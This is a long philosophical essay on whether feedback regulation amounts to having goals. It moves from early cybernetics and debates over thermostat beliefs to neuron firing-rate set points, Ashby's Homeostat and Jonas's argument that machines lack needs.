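In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow came close to accepting that regulation alone is enough for goals. Their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

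They proposed to classify the behaviour of any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown ball behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological, the traditional word for end-directed, if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object's remaining error relative to the goal guides it along the way.

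Rosenblueth and colleagues class some purposeful behaviour as non-teleological. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks they use "feedback" for both the signal from the goal that starts every purposeful act and the signals that only teleological acts keep receiving until they end.

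A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies as purposeful because it moves towards a final condition, whereas a clock runs in an orderly way but has no such condition. The paper does not mention thermostats, but a household heating system passes the same tests as the torpedo, because it supplies heat and the gap between the room's temperature and the set point controls when it does so.

The proposal's main merit is that it helped explain a disorder of human movement. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the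 cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

The same patient is a problem for their definition, however, which equates purpose with feedback control. His feedback has stopped reducing the error, but he is still trying to drink. The definition could still hold if some slower loop is working, since he may put the glass down and try again with both hands. In that case, though, an observer cannot find his goal by looking at the loop that moves his arm.

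### Taylor's objection that the definition admits too much

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to almost every term in the proposal. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then an object that stands still while others move around it is behaving.

Nahas also describes a roulette wheel with a weight added to one side and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. The clock reaches a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with the new year, so by the definition of a goal, its breakdown was purposeful. Since this is absurd, the definition must be wrong.

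Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock, because it receives no signals from midnight and no error guides it. The roulette wheel is harder to exclude. If someone turns its weighted side away from the bottom, gravity pulls it back, and the wheel rocks back and forth until it settles. A room under integral control also returns to its set point like a damped spring, so an observer limited to inputs and outputs could record the same curve from both. The requirement that purposeful behaviour be active would still exclude the wheel, which has no energy supply of its own.

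*Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply of the same year, gave up that requirement. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. But according to Nahas, they also revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. They could then no longer call Taylor's wheel a misreading, and had to say instead that it did not damage their account.

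Their defence was that science needs a concept of purpose that an observer can apply to an act without speculating about what is inside the object. *The Things We Do* quotes one of their examples, a car that chases a man along a road. They ask what difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. The argument runs:

1. The car with a human driver behaves purposefully.
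2. The car with mechanical controls behaves in the same way.
3. Whether behaviour is purposeful depends only on the behaviour.
4. So the car with mechanical controls behaves purposefully too.

The man in the road has the same reason to run whether a driver or mechanical controls are steering the car, and someone predicting where it will go can describe both cases the same way. But the third premise assumes what Taylor denied. Behaviour is evidence of other people's purposes but is distinct from them, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but is not the fever itself. The driver may have a purpose of his own, while the mechanical controls only carry out someone else's. The philosopher Hans Jonas later said roughly the same about torpedoes.

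The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917, long before cybernetics. Nahas reports that Perry saw that such devices compensate for changes in their surroundings, but thought it meaningless to say that they act *in order to* compensate. In later papers, Perry argued that talk of means and ends begins with trial-and-error learning, in which an animal has a lasting propensity that determines what counts as success and adopts particular actions because they succeed.

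A thermostat whose boiler has broken keeps calling for heat because it has no other response available. Fly neurons that lost one potassium current, by contrast, compensated with others. But the experiments do not show that the neurons tried out channels and kept those that worked, since an inherited response with several effectors would give the same result.

### Goals that do not exist

Taylor's other main objection was that people pursue things that aren't there. Perry had already given the example of a person hunting for a pin, which is purposeful even if there is no pin in the room. But the 1943 definition treats a goal as a correlation with another object or event, and a pin that doesn't exist cannot be correlated with anything or send the signals that are supposed to guide the search.

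One response is to say that the goal is a whole situation rather than an object. Edwin Holt, a colleague of Perry's, had said that complex behaviour is directed at a whole situation, and Nahas compares this with a passage in the 1950 reply. This response helps with goals such as safety, which is not an object, but not with the pin, because a situation that includes the pin is just as absent as the pin.

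Perry answered that the goal is hypothetical. The search is related to the pin as a key is to a lock that it would fit if the lock existed. This idea works well for a thermostat, whose set point can define a goal that the system never reaches. On the day that was too cold for the 3,000-watt heater, the room never reached 20°C, but 20°C was still the temperature at which the controller would have stopped raising the heater's output.

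What would end the search for the pin, though, can differ from what the search is for. The searcher would stop if he picked up a bit of wire and took it for a pin, but he wasn't looking for wire. The lamp beside the thermostat raises the same problem, since the goal could be a warm room or a warm sensor. The control law suggests a warm sensor, because the loop brings the sensor's temperature to the set point. Only someone who knows what the device is for would say that the lamp has caused an error.

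We would naturally say that the person with the wire *believes* he has found a pin. Taylor explained purpose in his own account in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. So if a thermostat has no beliefs, the reason must be something other than its lack of conscious thoughts.

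### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett on what a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1979 that a thermostat has beliefs. He allowed it only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He gave it one goal, that the room should be all right. His case was roughly this:

1. It is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person.
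2. To say that a person believes the room is too cold tells us what state she is in, what caused it and what she is likely to do about it.
3. A thermostat has a state that a cold room causes and that turns on the heating.
4. So it is legitimate to say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold.

McCarthy admitted that people don't need to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them. He chose thermostats as an example because their simplicity makes it clear what ascribing beliefs involves.

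McCarthy's argument is weakest where it assumes that "believes" gives the same information about a thermostat as about a person. A person who believes that the room is too cold may put on a jumper, shut a window, suspect that the boiler has failed, or lie about it to save money, depending on what else she believes and wants. The thermostat's state has only one effect, so saying that it "believes" the room is too cold tells us much less. McCarthy can accept this, but he then has to say that beliefs can be more or less like ours.

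In the 1980 article best known for its "Chinese room" argument against machine understanding, John Searle treated McCarthy's claim as an absurd consequence that refutes strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He argued that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so if strong AI implies that thermostats have beliefs, it is false. The thermostat objection is the same argument directed at homeostatic criteria instead of strong AI, and it rests on the same intuition.

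Science has overturned firm classifications before, such as that of whales as fish, but biologists had strong independent reasons for that change. McCarthy offered mainly a convenient way of speaking about thermostats, so Searle was entitled to want more before accepting that they have beliefs. Searle also said that real beliefs have a content that can be true or false, and that people hold them strongly or weakly, dogmatically or with hesitation. This part of his argument is less secure, because engineers can build a controller that estimates the room's temperature from several poor sensors, attaches a probability to the estimate and acts more cautiously when the probability is low. Such a device has something like strong and weak beliefs. Searle would certainly have denied that these are real beliefs, but the features he listed would not explain why.

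Daniel Dennett allowed the ascription and tried to take the sting out of it. On his view, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a method that he called the intentional stance. His argument from 1981 has these steps:

1. Anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs.
2. The stance predicts what a thermostat will do, although there is very little to predict.
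3. So a thermostat has beliefs of a minimal kind.
4. We could add to the thermostat piece by piece until it was as rich as any believer, and at no point would real belief suddenly begin.

Dennett argued that as a thermostat gains more sensors, information and controls, its states come to be about its own surroundings and little else. An ordinary thermostat's states are hardly about rooms, because the same controller would regulate the water in a tank if an engineer swapped the temperature sensor for a float and the boiler for a valve. If it also had cameras that detected people shivering, a plan of the house and a way to order fuel, it would be much harder to find another situation that its internal states fitted.

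The fourth step is plausible, but it doesn't support the third. Adding grains of sand one at a time eventually makes a heap, and no particular grain makes the difference, but a single grain is not a very small heap. Gradual change shows that there is no sharp boundary, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat has a little belief or none.

Dennett did not want his account of belief to include everything. One could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to, but this tells us nothing we did not already know from its being a lectern. Attributing a goal to a thermostat is more useful. Someone who knows only that it is "trying" to keep the house at 20°C can predict that the heating will come on when a window opens, without knowing whether the device contains a metal strip or a microchip. But someone who knows that Taylor's weighted roulette wheel "prefers" to rest heavy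 side down can also predict where it will stop without knowing about its bearings. If being predictable in this way is enough for belief, the wheel has beliefs too.

### Where a sensor gets its job

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske looked for the difference in the history of an internal state. On his account, one thing indicates another if, in the circumstances, the first would not occur without the second, as certain tracks in the snow indicate a deer. Indication therefore cannot be mistaken. If people in some wood make the same tracks with carved boots, tracks there do not indicate deer. Since beliefs can be mistaken, a belief must be more than an indicator. Dretske proposed that a belief is a state with the *function* of indicating something, and that it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

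The two-metal strip in an old thermostat still indicates its own temperature correctly when a lamp is beside it. It misrepresents the room only because people gave it the job of indicating the room's temperature. In a circuit breaker, the same kind of strip has the job of indicating excessive current, which heats it until it bends and cuts off the supply. The metal itself doesn't determine which job the strip has. If the householder decided to use the thermostat as a lamp detector, the strip's response to the lamp would no longer be a mistake.

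By comparison, a bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly can learn to avoid butterflies with the same markings. Some state of its visual system already indicated those markings, and because it did, the bad meal connects that state to turning away. Nobody assigned the state this role. If the bird later avoids a harmless species that looks the same, the mistake is the bird's own and does not depend on anyone's intentions.

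Natural selection can also give a state its function. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) describes selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures in organisms. If animals whose neurons adjusted their channels in response to calcium left more descendants because calcium tracks firing, then calcium in a neuron would have the function of indicating how much the cell has been firing. One could then say, without metaphor, that some neurons get their own activity wrong. This may have happened in the hippocampal cultures that failed to recover from the drug CNQX, if the drug disrupted the relation between firing and calcium.

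So the neuron has something that the thermostat lacks, and the difference does not come from the control law. It is unclear how much this helps a theory of mind, or even what the calcium signal was selected to do. Too much calcium can kill a neuron, so the loop may have spread because it kept calcium within safe limits, with steady firing as a by-product. If so, a neuron with normal calcium and an abnormal firing rate would not be in error. Recordings of how neurons behave now cannot settle this, because selection for safe calcium levels and selection for steady firing could produce the same loop.

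Dretske himself thought that beliefs require more than selection. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he argued that selection explains why animals with a certain wiring exist, whereas learning explains why a particular animal came to be wired as it is. On his view, what a state means helps explain what an individual does only if the state got its role from that individual's own past. A neuron seems to inherit the link between calcium and its channels. It adjusts how many channels it has but does not learn what calcium indicates, so by Dretske's standard it has a natural sensor but no beliefs.

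Having a function is also not enough for having a goal. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but few people would say that it wants to. If selection favoured firing-rate homeostasis, it did so because this helped whole animals survive and reproduce. In this way a neuron is rather like a thermostat, which also serves something larger than itself. If selected functions were enough for a mind, the pancreatic cells that regulate blood sugar would have minds too.

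### Evolved and trained controllers

An account based on history must also apply to machines with the right history. An engineer could generate a thousand control circuits at random, test each in a draughty room, copy those that keep the temperature steadiest, with small changes, and repeat this for many generations. In the winning circuit, one voltage might rise whenever the wind picks up, and the heater might respond before the room cools. The engineer never thought of measuring wind. The voltage is there because circuits in which it tracked the wind held the temperature better, so it seems to have acquired the function of indicating wind much as calcium acquired its function.

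Dretske's criterion is whether a state owes its role to what it indicates, regardless of who set the conditions for success. The engineer chose the test, but shepherds also chose which dogs to breed from, and nobody infers that a sheepdog's perceptions of sheep are the shepherd's. The engineer's choice may well matter, though, for whose *goal* the circuit serves.

Training during use comes closer still to what Dretske required. A controller might begin with no connection between a light sensor and the boiler, and form one because heating the house at dusk reduced its errors. Its own past would then explain why the sensor now affects the boiler. This goes further than a thermostat that learns when the household gets up, because that thermostat's designer has already decided that a certain number in memory stands for the waking hour, and experience only fills it in. Anyone who appeals to function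 to exclude thermostats must therefore be ready to accept that some trained controllers at least represent their surroundings.

Requiring a history of learning or selection raises a problem that Donald Davidson illustrated in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy would walk home and talk about philosophy, but by a strict historical standard it would have no beliefs, because it has no past of learning or selection. Some philosophers accept this. Others conclude that history is only the usual way to get the organisation that matters. A neuron assembled by chance would regulate its firing exactly as its natural twin does, so anyone who thinks regulation itself matters to mind has little reason to treat the two differently.

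### What a defender of the criterion must show

A defender of homeostasis can say that goals come in degrees and that a thermostat has one of the lowest degree, but the defender then needs a scale. The examples suggest that a system would rank higher for finding new means when the old ones fail, pursuing something absent, and having states that fit only one sort of surroundings. A cat ranks far above a thermostat on all three, while a single neuron ranks only slightly above it. None of the three consists in holding a variable steady, so regulation alone would put a system at the bottom of the scale, and other abilities would account for nearly everything that makes a cat's goals worth calling mental.

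The defender can instead hold that having a goal of one's own takes more than a control law, but must then say what else is needed and why it makes the goal belong to the system rather than to its maker or user. A function that comes from selection partly answers this, because it makes error independent of anyone's intentions. But it does not show that the neuron, as opposed to the animal, stands to gain or lose anything from its firing rate, and it does not explain the set point. A householder chose the thermostat's 20°C, but if nobody chose the neuron's 4 Hz, the defender has to explain what fixed it and whether that makes the target the neuron's own.

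## Set points that a system produces for itself

Many philosophers and biologists think it matters a great deal that nobody chose the neuron's set point. In their view, an organism's purposes come from the organism itself, so the neuron's target would be its own. The thermostat's target would be the householder's, because a machine gets its purposes from the people who build and use it.

So far this is mostly a negative claim, that no person fixed the set point. But no person fixed the position a boulder rocks back to after a push, and nobody thinks the boulder has a goal.

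### What fixes the rate

Consider again the neuron that adds receptors at a constant rate a and removes them at a rate proportional to its firing:

dg/dt = a − b r

The set point is again a/b. If a is 8 units of strength per day and b is 2 units per day for each hertz of firing, the neuron settles at 4 Hz. If a falls to 6, perhaps because the cell has less of an enzyme that helps make receptors, the neuron settles at 3 Hz.

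The cell also returns towards the new rate after a disturbance. Suppose its input is 1 and it is firing at 3 Hz, so g is 3. If the input then drops by half, firing falls to 1.5 Hz, but the cell now removes receptors more slowly than it adds them, so g climbs towards 6. After two days the rate is back to about 2.8 Hz. An experimenter who knew nothing about a and b would think that someone had changed the set point from 4 Hz to 3 Hz.

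Because the target depends only on the ratio, different changes inside the cell can produce the same target. Raising b to about 2.67 while a stays at 8 would also give 3 Hz. Doubling both rates would keep the target at 4 Hz but make the neuron return to it twice as fast.

Real cells are more complicated, but *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation from a Biologically Plausible Ion Channel Expression Model* (O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, 2014) derives a set point of this kind from general assumptions about how cells make proteins. In the model, calcium speeds up the production of an enzyme, which the cell breaks down at a constant rate because its machinery for doing so is already at full capacity. This reverses the receptor example, where production is constant and removal depends on activity. The amount of enzyme holds steady at only one calcium concentration,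 which is the ratio of the two rate constants. At any other concentration, the amount keeps changing, and so does the rate at which the cell makes the messenger RNA for its ion channels.

The enzyme therefore accumulates the error, as an integral controller does. The assumption about full capacity is essential because, if the cell broke down more enzyme whenever it had more, the amount of enzyme would settle at a steady level at any calcium concentration, and the neuron would have no single value to return to.

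O'Leary and colleagues also found that a cell can have too many set points. They simulated a neuron in which one regulator controlled an inward current and another controlled an outward current, with slightly different calcium targets. No calcium level could match both targets, so the errors kept accumulating and the two currents grew without limit. A house has the same problem if the heating is set to 22°C and the air conditioning to 20°C. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that a single master regulator is preferable and may be necessary. The two sensors that Kulik and colleagues proposed for fly neurons can avoid the conflict because one responds to activity and the other to the amount of a protein.

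Theorists often write the target into the equation as a given value, as *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* does for calcium. They do this for convenience, and it does not imply that the cell stores the number.

An old thermostat does not store a target either. Suppose the free end of its bimetal strip is 0.5 mm from the electrical contact at 25°C and moves 0.1 mm closer for each degree of cooling. The strip then touches the contact at 20°C. Turning the dial moves the contact, and widening the gap at 25°C to 0.7 mm lowers the set point to 18°C. The thermostat would work just as well without the numbers printed around the dial. Its set point depends on the lengths and metals of its parts, as the neuron's depends on reaction rates. So the lack of a stored target does not distinguish a neuron from a thermostat.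 They differ in that the neuron makes the enzymes that determine its reaction rates, whereas the thermostat had no part in making its strip.

### Turning down a neuron's set point

*Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility* (2019), by Boaz Styr and colleagues, reports something like a thermostat's dial in the metabolism of neurons. The researchers used gene-expression data from epilepsy patients and epileptic rats, along with a computer model of human metabolism, to search for genes whose loss would shift an epileptic brain's metabolism towards a healthy state. A leading candidate was the gene for DHODH, an enzyme in the inner membrane of mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy.

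They then grew mouse hippocampal neurons for about three weeks on plates with 120 electrodes and blocked the enzyme with teriflunomide, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Mean firing fell from 5.43 to 2.46 Hz. Cultures like these usually compensate for a disturbance within two days, but the treated ones showed no sign of doing so in that time. They returned to their original rate when the researchers removed the drug. Reducing DHODH genetically also lowered firing, by about 34%. Teriflunomide then had no significant further effect, which is good evidence that the drug works through this enzyme.

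The drug might have lowered the firing rate by disabling regulation altogether, rather than by lowering the set point. To find out, Styr and colleagues disturbed the treated networks a second time. They added baclofen, which quietens neurons, and firing dropped further, then climbed back to the reduced rate over the next two days. They gave other treated cultures TBOA, which raises activity by slowing the removal of the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Firing rose, then fell back to the reduced rate during the following day. Because the networks corrected their firing from both directions, they were still regulating it, but around a lower set point.

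The neurons also had enough energy to fire faster. Their synapses had normal levels of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, and firing increased about eightfold when the researchers blocked the main inhibitory receptors. Bam15 interferes with mitochondria more crudely, by partly disconnecting their use of oxygen from the production of ATP. A low dose reduced firing by about 42% but also impaired the networks' recovery from baclofen, so Bam15 seems to have damaged the regulation of firing, whereas teriflunomide lowered its set point.

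The researchers also injected teriflunomide into the brains of seven living mice. The average firing rate of 92 hippocampal neurons fell from 2.9 to 1.2 Hz and stayed low. The researchers did not disturb these neurons again to see whether their firing would return to the lower rate, so the evidence for a change of set point comes from the cultures. That evidence concerns the average rate of a network and does not show whether each cell has a target.

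In the simple model, blocking DHODH must have cut the ratio a/b by more than half while leaving the loop intact. Styr and colleagues leave open how it did so, and the calcium theory gives no clear prediction. Blocking the enzyme made the mitochondria take up more calcium during firing, so each pulse raised calcium in the rest of the synaptic terminal by less. A loop that held calcium steady would respond by making the neuron fire more. But the resting level of calcium in the terminal also rose, which would make the neuron fire less.

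This gives some support to the view that neurons produce their own set points, since the value depends on an enzyme the cell makes and on the state of its metabolism. But an experimenter changed that value by adding a chemical to the dish, much as a householder adjusts a thermostat. "Self-produced" therefore can't mean that outsiders are unable to alter the set point. That definition would also exclude people's goals. A drug that suppresses appetite changes how much someone wants to eat, but the remaining hunger is still their own.

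### Machines that search for their targets

Some ordinary machines produce their own set points, if all that requires is that no person picks the value. A solar panel's power is its voltage multiplied by its current. The power is zero at zero voltage, and also at the panel's highest voltage, where the current is zero, so the voltage that gives the most power lies in between. That voltage shifts with sunlight and temperature, so the manufacturer cannot set it in advance, and the inverter that connects the panel to the house has to search for it.

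One common method changes the voltage in small steps. Suppose the panel is running at 30 volts and 8.0 amps, which gives 240 watts. The inverter raises the voltage to 31, the current drops to 7.9 amps, and the power rises to about 245 watts. Because the power rose, the inverter takes another step in the same direction. At 32 volts the current is 7.6 amps and the power falls to about 243 watts, so the inverter reverses. It keeps stepping back and forth around 31 volts until conditions change. Meanwhile, a faster loop holds the panel at whatever voltage the search has reached.

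The search can go wrong because the inverter cannot separate the effect of its own step from the effect of the weather. If a cloud arrives just as the inverter steps from 30 to 31 volts, the power may fall to 120 watts, and the inverter will reverse even though the step was in the right direction.

Engineers call the general method extremum-seeking control. Instead of taking separate steps, many controllers add a small, steady oscillation to the target. Let V be the current estimate of the best voltage, P(V) the power, and A the size of the oscillation. If A is small, then approximately

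P(V + A sin ωt) = P(V) + A P′(V) sin ωt

P′(V) is the slope of the power curve at V. Multiplying the measured power by sin ωt and averaging over a whole cycle removes the constant term and leaves A P′(V)/2. The controller then changes V in proportion to this average:

dV/dt = K A P′(V)/2

V rises when it is below the peak, where the slope is positive, and falls when it is above the peak, where the slope is negative. It settles at the peak, where the slope is zero. This is integral control again, with the slope in place of the error.

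A thermostat could work the same way. It might vary the temperature slightly from day to day, count how often people in the house press "too hot" or "too cold", and move towards the temperature that gets the fewest presses. It could settle on 20.7°C, a temperature nobody had chosen. If the problem with an ordinary thermostat is that a person sets its target, this thermostat doesn't have that problem.

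Even with this search, it seems very unlikely that the thermostat has a goal of its own. The occupants no longer choose the temperature, but the designer decided that fewer complaints are better, just as an engineer decided that an inverter should increase power. If one sign in the software were reversed, the inverter would search in the same way for the voltage at which the panel produced the least power. The machine works out a value by a standard that it did not produce, so the earlier question about the dial also applies to the standard.

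The model neuron is cruder than the inverter. Its rates a and b are fixed, and it doesn't try alternatives or compare results. Anyone who thinks a system makes a target its own by computing it should therefore rank the inverter above the neuron.

### Ashby's Homeostat

Ashby's Homeostat, a machine that kept itself stable when disturbed, could change its own wiring. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a unit's magnet swung from its central position, the more current the unit sent to the other three. The currents it received from them pushed its own magnet one way or the other. The sign and strength of these connections determined whether the magnets settled at the centre or kept swinging further out.

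Ashby fitted each of the four units with a rotary switch that controlled some of its connections. Each switch had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations across the four switches, and he took the settings from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. The switch kept moving until a setting brought the magnet back and the relay opened.

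In one demonstration Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection, so that the feedback increased any deviation. The first new setting happened to make the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection a second time, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine, and the Homeostat reached connections that were stable with the fibre in place. An ordinary autopilot cannot change its own connections in this way. If a mechanic connects it to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will increase any small roll until the plane turns over.

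The Homeostat tries different responses and keeps one that succeeds, which roughly meets Perry's requirement for talking of means and ends. But it finds only new means. Ashby fixed the central position to which the magnets returned and the limits within which they stayed, whatever the switches did. He could have given the machine a different goal by moving those limits, and nothing in its random search would have counteracted the change.

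Philosophers still disagree about what the Homeostat shows. Stefano Franchi has argued that it helps us explore the idea that life is fundamentally heteronomous, or governed from outside. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, a commentary on his article, accepts this as an interpretation of the Homeostat but rejects it as a theory of life, because living beings actively pursue goals. Another commentary, *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, argues that Ashby was investigating adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. This seems the better account, since the Homeostat is impressively adaptive but does not determine what it adapts for.

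### Three senses of "self-produced"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for three properties. A set point is *computed* if a process inside the system works out its value from present conditions. It is *home-made* if the system itself makes the parts that fix the value. It is *answerable* to the system's continuation if the value depends on what the system needs to keep existing, so that a bad value puts the system at risk.

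These properties can occur separately, as two imaginary machines help to show. One is a thermostat with a small 3D printer attached. A plastic spacer sets the gap between the thermostat's strip and its contact, and the printer replaces the spacer when it wears out each month. The other is a robot that learns how low its battery can run before it must return to its charger, and raises that threshold in cold weather, when the battery drains faster.

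| System | Computed? | Home-made? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | No | No | No |
| Solar inverter | Yes | No | No |
| Ashby's Homeostat | No | No | No |
| Thermostat that prints its spacer | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that adjusts its charging threshold | Yes | No | Only loosely |
| Neuron | Not in the simple model | Yes | Possibly |

The robot's entry is "only loosely" because a flat battery stops the robot without destroying it. Someone can recharge it a week later, and it will work as well as before.

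The thermostat with the printer is an awkward case for anyone who rests the whole argument on the fact that a neuron makes its own parts. The thermostat's set point depends on a part it made, and would eventually drift if the printer stopped. Yet the printer does not seem to bring the thermostat any closer to having a goal. One could object that the printer makes only one small part, from a drawing that someone else supplied, while a neuron makes a great many of its parts, including much of the machinery that makes the others. This is a large difference of degree, but a defender of the argument still has to explain why making more parts should matter to having goals.

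### Fitch on cells that rebuild themselves

In *Nano-intentionality* (2008), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch argues that living cells have an intrinsic goal-directedness, which shows in their ability to rearrange their own material structure in response to damage, the distribution of nutrients and other things that happen to them. He calls this "nano-intentionality", from "intentionality", the philosophical term for the property by which a thought or a sentence is about something. Fitch regards nano-intentionality as a necessary building block for thought, though he does not claim that a cell thinks. In his view, brains have it because their neurons do, and no existing computer or computer component has it.

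Fitch's claim covers cells with a nucleus (eukaryotic cells), such as amoebas and neurons. An amoeba that meets an obstacle or is wounded can form a shape it has never had before. A transistor carries out the same operation until it fails, whatever has happened to it. The Homeostat falls somewhere between them. Its history determines which connections it uses, but it can select only from settings that Ashby wired in. The same is true of reprogrammable chips, which already existed when Fitch was writing. Software can change which of their circuits are connected, but the chips do not grow new ones.

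Conscious Entities' *Archive for September, 2008* (2008), from a blog on the philosophy of mind, raises several difficulties, including that Fitch compares cells with transistors, which may be the wrong level. A computer could simulate the parts of an amoeba, perhaps down to its molecules, and the simulated amoeba would then rearrange its simulated structure. Fitch cannot easily rule this out on principle, since he holds that nano-intentionality is a wholly material and natural property. He could reply that the hardware would not have rearranged itself, and that simulating a repair does not repair anything. The strength of that reply depends on whether it matters what a system is made of or only how it is organised.

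Another difficulty is that Fitch also relies on organisation. According to the post, he holds that full intentionality arises only when cells together form a system that can model its options and accept or reject them. One might expect a computer to have this sort of ability. The post also says that Dennett, whom one would expect to disagree with Fitch, regarded the dispute as a misunderstanding and said he agreed with him.

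The most serious objection concerns the amoeba's directedness. Conscious Entities divides it into two components. One is the amoeba's fitness to go on surviving, which is no more about anything than a black cloud's fitness to produce rain. The other is a purpose that we read into the amoeba, as we read the purpose of digging into a spade. The post argues that once we remove both, Fitch has no basis for his account.

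This overlooks the fact that amoebas, unlike clouds, have a history of natural selection, which can give their repairs a function. But if Fitch relies on that history, the cell's goal-directedness begins to look as if it came from evolution.

### Whether evolution turned the dial

Critics can press this point against every claim that neurons set their own targets:

1. The rates that fix a neuron's set point depend on its genes.
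2. The neuron has those genes because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce.
3. So a process outside the neuron, and earlier than it, fixed its set point.
4. The same is true of a thermostat that left the factory with its dial glued in place.
5. So the neuron's set point is no more its own than the thermostat's.

Evolution, unlike a factory, works without an intended target, but that gives no positive reason to call the target the neuron's. The same reasoning would also apply to heating circuits that an engineer bred by selection. If the engineer let the set points vary too, and copied the circuits from the houses that used the least fuel, some circuit might end up maintaining 17.3°C, a figure nobody had chosen.

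A defender can also dispute the first premise. Neurons in the same animal share nearly all their genes, yet Hengen and colleagues found that individual neurons in rats' visual cortex returned to different rates. So genes alone do not determine the set point, and the cell's development must contribute something. O'Leary and colleagues treat the rates in their model as fixed but think it entirely plausible that they change as a neuron matures. This correction is fair, but it doesn't help the defender much. Thermostats from a single production line also switch at slightly different temperatures because no two strips are exactly alike, and we do not conclude that each has settled on its own preference.

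Ashby had a more general version of the objection. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he claimed in a 1962 paper that there is really no such thing as self-organisation. The reasoning is that a system changes according to some rule and, however much its behaviour varies, it has not reorganised itself unless that rule changes. Something other than the rule must then have changed it. One can always redraw the system's boundary to include this other thing, but the larger system will follow a rule of its own. In the Homeostat, for example, the magnets seem to acquire new ways of behaving, but the magnets and switches together obey one law throughout.

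If this argument shows that neurons do not set their own targets, it shows the same about people. A woman who gives up law to become a gardener changes her goals for reasons that depend on other things she cares about, and those ultimately come from her genes, her upbringing and what has happened to her. Most of us would still say that the garden is her project. An outside origin therefore can't be enough to make a goal someone else's. The step from 3 to 5 fails, so we can't decide whose goal it is by finding out who or what first set the target.

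A more promising approach is to look at what the system does with its set point now. A glued dial stays where it is even when the thermostat is off, but a neuron's set point depends on enzymes that wear out, and it would not last if the cell stopped replacing them. Evolution explains why the cell makes these enzymes and not others, but the cell's present activity keeps the set point in existence. The thermostat with the printer does a little of this too, but replacing the spacer does nothing to keep the printer going, whereas a neuron whose firing strays too far from its set point may not survive to make more enzymes.

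The DHODH experiment offers a possible example. Blocking the enzyme reduced the mitochondria's spare capacity, the extra respiration they can supply when demand rises. Styr and colleagues suggest that firing less may be an adaptive response that saves energy and helps keep the tissue alive. If so, the lower set point can be judged by what the cells need. But they did not test this, and a change can help the animal without helping the cell. When they gave mice a drug that causes seizures, teriflunomide reduced the proportion that had full convulsions from 57% to 15%. This was good for the mice, but it doesn't show that their neurons were in danger. A better test would be to drive treated neurons at their old rate for several weeks and see whether more of them died than untreated neurons firing at the same rate. The Homeostat needs no such test, because a magnet could stay at 50° for years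 without harming the machine.

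## Regulation on which the regulator's own existence depends

### Jonas on machines without needs

Ashby could have switched the Homeostat off for a year and found it unchanged, but a mouse would die if its bodily regulation stopped. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this difference central to his case against cybernetics in a 1953 essay, which he reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. He argued that a feedback mechanism exists whether or not it is running, while an organism's existence consists in its activity and ends when that activity stops.

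Jonas accepted that a target-seeking torpedo reaches an end and that feedback steers it there, but he denied that the end is the torpedo's own. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if it needs something.
2. It needs something only if its existence depends on what it does.
3. A feedback machine exists whatever it does.
4. So a feedback machine has no purpose of its own.

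An obvious objection is that engines also need fuel. Jonas replied that fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it. A car stays intact when it runs out of petrol, but an animal dies if it goes without food for long enough.

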